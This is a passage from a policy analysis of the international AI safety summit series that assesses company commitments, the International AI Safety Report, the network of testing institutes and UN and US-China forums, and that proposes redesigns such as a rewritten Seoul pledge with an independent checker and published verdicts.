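Nobody has scored the Seoul commitments in as much depth as an earlier set of eight voluntary promises, which President Biden's White House obtained from 15 AI companies in 2023. Apple joined them in 2024. The promises covered subjects such as testing models with simulated attacks, sharing information about dangers, and protecting *model weights*, the files of numbers that contain what a model has learned. Anybody who steals the weights can run the model without its owner's safeguards.

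Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the original wording. They collected what each company had published by the end of 2024 and answered every question for all 16 companies, making 480 judgements. Two researchers scored each one separately and agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest. A company got a point only if public documents showed that it had done what it promised.

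| | Average score |
|---|---|
| All 16 companies | 53% |
| Highest (OpenAI) | 83% |
| Lowest (Apple) | 13% |
| The seven companies that signed in July 2023 | 69% |
| The eight that signed in September 2023 | 45% |
| Promise on marking AI-made images and sound | 92% |
| Promise on rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Promise on protecting model weights | 17% |

Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that let the American institute test their models.

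Some of these figures make the companies' conduct look worse than it was, and others make it look better. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight headings, and they have good reason not to describe their security in detail. A zero on model weights therefore means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence, and the company may still guard its weights well. A company that made no models that generate images or sound automatically got full marks for labelling such content, which added four of the 30 points, or 13 percentage points, to its score.

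The early signatories scored higher, but Wang and colleagues suspect that those companies' existing business already fitted the promises better. They could not tell whether the commitments had changed what any company did, and they recommend that companies report on this after six months. They also advise governments to write promises that are specific and suited to each kind of company. The nuclear house gifts had both qualities. The Seoul commitments were more specific than the White House ones, because a company either has a published framework or does not, but the signatories again had nobody to report to.

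### What continues between summits

Work on two parts of the Bletchley and Seoul agreements continues without waiting for the next host. One is the International AI Safety Report, an assessment led by Bengio. He and his colleagues published an interim version for Seoul, a full report in January 2025 for Paris and a second in February 2026 for New Delhi, with two shorter updates between the two full reports. About 100 experts contributed, many nominated by governments. Brookings describes the 2026 report as unusually concrete about tests and safeguards, and frank about how weak many of the tests still are.

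Governments do not negotiate the text of the Safety Report, just as they do not edit the ozone panels' advice. But the ozone parties need that advice to make their decisions, while no AI summit has had a decision on its agenda that depended on the report. After Bengio presented it in New Delhi, the delegates adopted a declaration that mentioned none of the risks in the report. The United States backed the first edition but withheld its support from the 2026 one.

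The national institutes work together through a network that started in San Francisco in November 2024. Its first members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The members dropped the word "safety" from the network's name, as the British and American institutes had already done with theirs.

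The network's work has changed less than its name. Members run the same tests on the same models and compare results to see where they depend on who runs the test. Their joint exercises have covered models' behaviour in about ten languages and the safety of *AI agents*, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. The American centre has stayed involved, Brookings notes, even though Michael Kratsios, the White House official who led the delegation in New Delhi, told the summit that his government "totally" rejects global governance of AI. Even a government hostile to international rules seems able to accept comparing measurements. The network does no more than this, since it has no power to act on a bad result.

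### The UN and the two largest powers

Governments have meanwhile set up other forums to discuss AI. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, following digital principles that member states had adopted the year before. The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity and write a yearly summary of the evidence for the dialogue. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. If the Assembly had required consensus, either country could have blocked the appointments.

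The first dialogue, held in Geneva in July 2026, drew several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). It coincided with AI for Good, a large UN technology event, as Euronews' *AI for Good summit takes place in Geneva* (2026) reported. Rösti spoke there for a coalition of about 40 countries, calling for AI to be firmly anchored in human rights, and announced the dates of the 2027 summit. The dialogue ends with a summary by its chairs, so participants don't have to agree on a text or promise anything. The UN panel's subject also overlaps heavily with the Safety Report's, though the panel answers to all UN members.

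The United States and China have started talking about AI outside the summits. After the two countries met in September 2026, Washington announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In November President Trump said that he and President Xi had agreed in Shenzhen on the need for some "joint guardrails", but he gave no details. Neither government has published rules for how the channel would work, so it is not yet clear whether officials could use it in an emergency.

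The channel still matters for judging the summits. When the two most important AI powers decided they needed a way to handle incidents, they set one up between themselves. If the summits had been a useful dormant forum, they would have been the obvious place to do this. The earlier summits may have made the bilateral talks easier, since American and Chinese officials had signed the same text at Bletchley Park. But the two countries' first official meeting on AI, in May 2024, and their understanding that year on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons probably did more.

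### Gray's method applied to the summits

Gray's grid, which compares trends in meetings and outputs, gives three different answers for this series, depending on what one counts.

| What counts as a meeting | What counts as an output | Trend in each | Gray's category |
|---|---|---|---|
| main summits | new agreements on severe risks | both falling | decline |
| main summits | every declaration, charter, platform and pledge | meetings falling, outputs rising | change |
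| summits and working groups | every declaration, charter, platform and pledge | both rising | life (growth) |

The gap between main summits has grown from seven months to nine, then twelve, and will be sixteen before Geneva. However, India ran seven working groups to prepare for New Delhi, and these produced a charter, several platforms and several sets of guidelines. But by a rough count, new agreements on severe risks fell from three at Bletchley Park (the declaration, the testing agreement and the scientific report) and four in Seoul (the leaders' declaration, the ministers' statement, a plan for the institutes' network and the company commitments) to none in Paris or New Delhi.

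Gray advises counting the outputs that fit an organisation's mandate, which an analyst can look up in a treaty. The AI summits have no treaty, so anyone applying the method has to decide what the series is for, which is disputed. Four meetings are also too few to show a trend with any confidence.

The last step of her method, finding the constraint, gives a clearer result. The institutes and the Safety Report have continued to provide technical work that governments could use. Governments have not asked for it, and the American government has said plainly that it does not want international rules. The constraint is weak political demand, which a better-staffed summit would not remove.

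### Loss of purpose or deliberate widening?

Critics think the summits have drifted from their task. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, told Nolan that people discussed dangers from child safety to loss of control in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", yet none of it reached the official outcome. Company leaders told the summit that AI able to match humans at most tasks might be only years away. IAPS contrasts those forecasts with a declaration made up largely of phrases from earlier UN resolutions. Some policymakers thought the event felt more like a trade fair, and Brookings describes it in nearly the same words.

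Singh and colleagues, who wrote their essays from India, see the New Delhi summit as a correction to Bletchley Park, which they think let the few countries with advanced AI companies define the problem for everybody else. They argue that most governments will never build a frontier model, and need to know who controls the computing power and whether AI works in their languages. India put those questions at the centre and won the support of 90 countries, including two that had refused to sign in Paris. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about AI risks, called it a good sign that companies had made any commitments at all in New Delhi, and hoped these would lead to binding agreements between governments.

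The signatures partly support the second reading. Only three African countries endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, whereas twelve endorsed the one from New Delhi. Of the 90 countries that endorsed the New Delhi declaration, 64 had not been at Bletchley Park. But their arrival does not explain why severe risks disappeared from the text, because 26 of the original 28 governments, all but Nigeria and Turkey, signed it too. They had warned of catastrophe in 2023, yet in 2026 they accepted a declaration that left the subject out, and nothing in the newcomers' priorities required them to. One text can cover both language tests and severe risks, and the company promises could have done so.

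American policy is a better explanation for the omission. The Trump administration refused the Paris statement, which mentioned AI safety six times, and accepted the New Delhi one, which did not mention it and called almost everything voluntary. India gained the American signature, and probably a few others, partly by asking for less. Downs and colleagues would expect this, since shallow agreements are easier to join. The wider participation and the loss of depth were both real and deliberate, although India may have thought the wider participation was worth it.

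Wider participation could still help with severe risks later. A government with no testing institute or experience of AI diplomacy can do little about a dangerous model that reaches its hospitals or power grid. If the 64 newcomers send officials who return to Geneva and learn what the institutes' tests can show, this may prepare them better than any declaration would.

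## Which design features would help AI safety cooperation last

Switzerland has about six months left to decide what to ask of governments and companies at the Geneva summit. Researchers have published several plans for redesigning the summit series. They broadly agree that the summits need more continuity, but disagree about who should take part and how much authority a continuing body should have. Much of their evidence comes from forums on other subjects, such as nuclear material and carbon emissions, so the plans depend on how closely AI resembles those subjects.

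### What researchers have proposed

The most detailed plan is *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a memo that 30 authors published shortly before the Paris summit. They recommend:

- a core track on governing advanced AI for a group of leading states and companies, and a second track on AI in the public interest for a wider group;
- a small team that stays on from one summit to the next and works alongside the host's staff;
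- a troika of hosts, with a roadmap covering several years;
- hosts that the core states choose two years ahead;
- an interim meeting between annual summits, where ministers and experts check progress on earlier promises.

Velasco and colleagues want a core track because no other forum deals mainly with the most capable systems, and because small groups reach agreement more easily. The continuing team and the troika would preserve records and contacts when the host changes. Velasco and colleagues don't propose a full secretariat, which would be expensive and might put off governments that want to shape their own summit.

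The authors include Yoshua Bengio, several Chinese researchers, two Google DeepMind employees and Henry de Zoete, who led the British government's work on the Bletchley Park summit. They know the series well, but some have a stake in it. They list the advantages and drawbacks of each option, which is useful but does not test which design works. They think that sustained political will matters more than any particular structure. Governments have already adopted one part of the plan by naming hosts two years ahead.

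Velasco, in *The AI Summit Series*, an essay for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), argues that the summits should fill a narrow niche, bringing governments, companies and campaigners together, dealing mainly with advanced AI, and following the work of the safety institutes closely. Ministers and chief executives already have the G7, the G20, the OECD and Davos, so she expects them to skip a summit that offers nothing different. Dennis, Clifford and colleagues, in *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, also for GovAI, suggest that securing existing promises may matter more than obtaining stronger ones, because asking for too much too quickly could drive participants away.

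Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA, which would grow out of the summits and the institutes' network. It would first test models and agree safeguards, and later monitor compliance and inspect data centres. By contrast, Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) argues that crowded summits will not produce solutions. It favours small expert or regional groups, whose results larger meetings could take up later.

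### Deliverables

AI companies have made three joint promises since September, none of them at a summit in the series. In one, at the White House, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to independent audits and board-level oversight of their safety controls. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but that nobody announced a way to enforce it. In another, LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, several developers accepted ten principles in early December that the Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit, had drafted after a meeting with King Charles III.

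Between these two, on 9 November, President Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers in Paris and by video. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, but Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) counted six governments and ten companies. The American treasury secretary took part, but the United States did not sign, nor did China, Google or Meta. The text covers severe risks that the New Delhi declaration left out, including loss of control. In it, developers promised to be able to shut down their models even during training. It cites the Seoul commitments as groundwork but does not mention New Delhi.

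Like many summit communiqués, the Paris text sets no deadlines, names nobody to check the promises and contains no shared limits on risk. Developers will support outside testing "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company could keep this promise without changing anything. Cann and colleagues did not track the nuclear communiqués because they contained similar phrases.

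An AI deliverable on the model of the nuclear house gifts would be one action by one government or company. For example, a government could promise that by a set date its testing institute would have a legal right of access to new models. Only the government or company making the pledge would have to agree, which is a great advantage because the United States and China seldom sign the same text. The Swiss would have to ask for each pledge in the coming months, as American embassies did before 2010. Governments and companies would tend to offer what was easy, so the Swiss would also need to say which actions they wanted.

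### A Seoul pledge, rewritten

In Seoul, companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its severe risks below their thresholds. The table shows that promise rewritten for an imaginary developer, Company A.

| Part | Seoul version | Rewritten version |
|---|---|---|
| Action | no development or deployment if risks exceed the company's thresholds | no release or general use by staff until the checker finds the model within the thresholds that applied when training began |
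| Owner | the company | Company A's chief executive, who reports to each summit in person |
| Date | a framework before the Paris summit | thresholds by 21 June 2027, and a result within 30 days of each release |
| Evidence | a published framework | test results, safeguards, a list of all frontier models and a log of every change to the thresholds |
| Checker | none | Britain's AI Security Institute, which publishes a verdict of "kept", "broken" or "not enough evidence" |
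| Starting point | none | a statement of what Company A already does |
| Expiry | none | 30 June 2029, unless the company renews the pledge with updated thresholds |

Suppose Company A finishes training a model on 1 October 2027 and gives the institute access that day. Three weeks later, the institute finds that the model exceeds the threshold for help with cyberattacks. Company A adds safeguards, but the institute's testers get past them on 5 November. By 26 November the testers have failed to get past a second version of the safeguards, and the company releases the model on 29 November. The institute publishes its verdict by 29 December, so the public can see why the check delayed the release by about eight weeks.

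If Company A raises its threshold on 25 October and releases the model without further safeguards, it could still say under the Seoul version that it had kept its promise. The rewritten version would apply the old threshold because training began before the change, so the verdict would be "broken". The new threshold would apply only to models whose training began after the change.

Stating what Company A already does helps outsiders see what the pledge adds. If the company had always given the institute six weeks of access, they would know that the pledge added only the published verdict and the duty to wait for it.

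The pledge has an end date because thresholds for 2027 models will probably be out of date by 2029. But a company could let its pledge lapse just before a troublesome release, so the pledge should cover every model whose training starts before the expiry date, and past verdicts should stay public.

Company A and the institute could agree to this without approval from the whole summit, but the company's home government would have to tolerate a foreign body testing its most valuable technology. If Company A were American, Washington might insist on its own testing centre. That would be an acceptable substitute if the centre published its verdicts.

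The harder problem is competition. Suppose a company loses 6 by waiting for the checker if its rivals do not wait and 1 if they do, and gains 3 when all the leading developers test properly. A company that signs alone loses 6, but if all of them sign, each gains 2. A company that stays out while the others sign could do even better. The pledge could therefore be designed to take effect only after all the leading developers have signed. A company that refused would then get 0 instead of 2, because the pledge would not apply to anyone.

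This rule would give every company a veto, much as consensus gives one to every government at the climate conferences. The six that signed at the White House would be an obvious starting group, since they have already accepted audits in principle. But none of them is Chinese, and an American company could reasonably ask why it should wait if its Chinese rivals would not. Letting the pledge start with five of the six would remove the veto but would leave one company free to rush ahead.

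### Reporting

The institutes' network already has the beginnings of a reporting system. The Paris signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their tests in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. They also saw value in a shared way of classifying incidents. But they did not say who would read the results and follow up with questions, and this kind of review seems to matter most in the regimes against torture and money laundering.

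Interim meetings could provide this. Velasco and colleagues would use them to track earlier promises, and Dennis and colleagues want companies to update summit attendees on their safety frameworks. In Geneva, each Seoul signatory could report before anyone announced a new pledge. GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) also recommends having a way to track results in place before the summit. It summarises a Swiss consultation that received 55 written submissions and included a discussion among 42 participants. The organisers did not draw a representative sample, and the report is not government policy.

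The companies would have to agree to share information, because they hold nearly all of it. Their lawyers may well advise against it, since a candid incident report might give evidence to people suing the company. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic has told investors that its systems could expose it to "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A detailed test result might also show attackers what to try.

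Confidential reporting would reduce both dangers, but outsiders would learn as little from it as they do from many of the biological weapons forms. The rewritten pledge gives the details to the checker and only the verdict to the public, which is a reasonable compromise if people trust the checker.

Staff can supply evidence that a company would rather not share, much as campaign groups do in their shadow reports on torture. *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face breach. Governments promised in Paris to provide secure channels for whistleblowers, and each could set one up without waiting for the others.

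### End dates

None of the main plans gives the summit series an end date. Velasco and colleagues recommend regular reviews of its structure. In her GovAI essay, Velasco proposes working groups that carry over between summits, with room to add, merge or remove them. The G20's experience suggests that hosts will add groups more readily than remove them. Instead, a group could end after two summits unless at least five governments promised staff or money to continue it. The hosts could adopt this rule themselves, since the series has no charter to amend.

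The series could have a similar rule. Governments could agree in Geneva that the 2028 summit will be the last unless a minimum number of them commit to carry out specific work before the next one. Finding a willing host would no longer be enough to continue the series.

Closing the summit series would be risky because governments might find it hard to recreate in a crisis. According to Dennis and colleagues, who wrote before the UN set up its own AI dialogue, the summits were the only AI forum outside the UN where China considered itself a founding member. If renewal required consensus, one hostile government could also end the series, as Russia ended the UN panel on North Korea. It would be safer to put end dates on working groups and pledges, and perhaps on the summits, but not on the institutes or the International AI Safety Report.

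### Technical bodies

No summit decision yet depends on the work of Bengio's team or the institutes' network. The core states could change this by deciding at every summit whether the shared tests still suit the latest models. They would then need the scientists' advice, as the parties to the ozone treaty do when they adjust their limits. Under the memo's plan, officials would discuss an interim version of the scientific report at the meeting between summits, which would give them time to prepare the decision.

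A small permanent team would be cheap by summit standards. If ten people cost 200,000 francs each a year, the team would cost 2 million, a third of the estimated price of the main Geneva event. Agreeing on where to base it would be harder than paying for it. Velasco and colleagues point out that China does not belong to the OECD, so it might not trust a team based there. The institutes' network has the same problem, because China is not a member.

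Belfield's agency would have much more power. A developer that refused oversight could not gather the large number of advanced chips needed to train a frontier model, and states without certified regulation could not import those chips. Most reporting systems have no such consequence. But Beijing would have little reason to join, because the plan builds on export controls that China already faces and pairs the agency with an American-led project to develop frontier AI. Washington would also have to accept international inspectors. Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades.

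The small groups that Chatham House favours could start without the US or Chinese government. Scientists from rival countries may agree on how to measure a danger even when their governments disagree about regulating it. But Chatham House also expects many international efforts to make no progress without the two governments. Even if a small group wrote a good test, it would still need a government or a customer to make companies use it.

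### Membership

Velasco and colleagues list 15 countries and the EU as likely members of the core track. The list includes the United States, China, India, Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but no country from Africa or Latin America. Most of the countries that endorsed the New Delhi declaration, including Switzerland, would be limited to the second track. Under the memo's rules, only core members could host, so Switzerland, the next host, would not have qualified.

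A small group is practical here, as it was at the nuclear summits, because few countries are home to frontier developers. But people in other countries also face the risks. Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, point out that even the open summit in New Delhi kept civil society groups out of its main discussions. Its dates clashed with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. Alanoca and Okolo ask for financial support for participants in Geneva, one of the world's most expensive cities.

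DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) supports leaving global governance to the UN and criticises the New Delhi declaration for not mentioning the UN's scientific panel or its dialogue. The UN has more legitimacy than any core group, but Dennis and colleagues doubt that it is a good place for major powers to work out detailed technical agreements. They suggest that a leading AI state could co-host each summit with another country. Excluded governments could also receive the checkers' verdicts and question companies about them, which would put little burden on the core group.

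Access and growth will compete with safety for attention in any format. Two tracks would protect some time for safety, but the host and the press could still concentrate on investment deals. Frontier safety was not one of the five priority areas in the Swiss consultation, although some of the suggested tools, such as incident-reporting formats, would help with it. Access and safety could also support each other. The agency Belfield proposes would share the benefits of AI as well as monitor safeguards, and the ozone fund worked on a similar exchange. With such an exchange, governments that mainly want computing power or better models for their languages would have a reason to support testing.

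The core group would be of little use without the United States and China. The Trump administration rejects global governance of AI, but it signed the voluntary text in New Delhi and obtained its own pledges from American companies. It might therefore accept a public register of company promises, with testing by national institutes, but it seems unlikely to accept a secretariat with powers over American firms. China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the two powers as moving apart. A register would suit China too if its own institutes could do the testing, but other governments would have to decide whether to trust the results.

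### Where the comparisons break

The nuclear summits met every two years, which suited a subject that changed slowly. AI summits are yearly at best, and sixteen months will separate New Delhi from Geneva. If developers replaced their best models every four months, they would release four generations between the two meetings. Dennis and colleagues thought a gap of six to nine months might suit the pace of AI, but doubted that heads of government could keep it up. The rewritten pledge therefore uses the start of training and the release of a model as its deadlines. Leaders could review the results once a year, but could not do the checks themselves.

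An AI company has to keep its promise again with every new model, unlike a country that completes its pledge once it ships its uranium abroad. The follow-through rate is therefore a poor guide, because a company that keeps its pledge for nine models and breaks it for the tenth scores 90 per cent, even though the tenth may be the one that causes a disaster. Reviewers should publish a verdict on each model instead of an average.

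AI promises are harder to keep than nuclear ones because holding back a model reduces some risks but, unlike guarding uranium, may also give rivals an advantage. Some steps, such as protecting model weights from theft, benefit the company that takes them. These are the closest equivalents to removing uranium from a badly guarded reactor, and the Swiss might get commitments to take them more easily than promises to delay a release.

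Scientists found the illegal CFC-11 emissions by sampling the air, without help from the factories. Outsiders can test an AI model after its release, but cannot easily detect one that a company uses only internally. Belfield thinks chips could solve this, because frontier training needs large, visible data centres and a few companies dominate the supply chain. At many stages only one to three companies make the necessary equipment, compared with 6 to 59 for sensitive nuclear goods. He admits his plan would be much less convincing if developers learned to train powerful models with fewer chips or across many scattered sites.

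Perlo (2025), in *After Paris*, compares the AI summits with the climate conferences. Governments began work on binding climate targets in 1995, before the scientific consensus was as strong as it is now, yet took 21 conferences to reach the Paris Agreement. Perlo wants leaders to start discussing binding AI agreements now, so that they have a draft ready when the dangers become clearer. Preparing a text early would be sensible and have little downside. But binding rules were not enough for the Kyoto Protocol, which, by Perlo's account, the United States never ratified, partly because China was exempt from cuts. An AI treaty that bound only one of the two countries would probably fail in the same way.

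Perlo acknowledges that military rivalry makes AI harder to negotiate than emissions, and that far fewer countries control AI. The smaller number could help, because the United States and China do not need the consent of 198 parties to agree on what counts as a serious AI incident or whom to call about one. If they agreed on this through their new bilateral channel, the Swiss could invite other governments in Geneva to adopt the same definitions.
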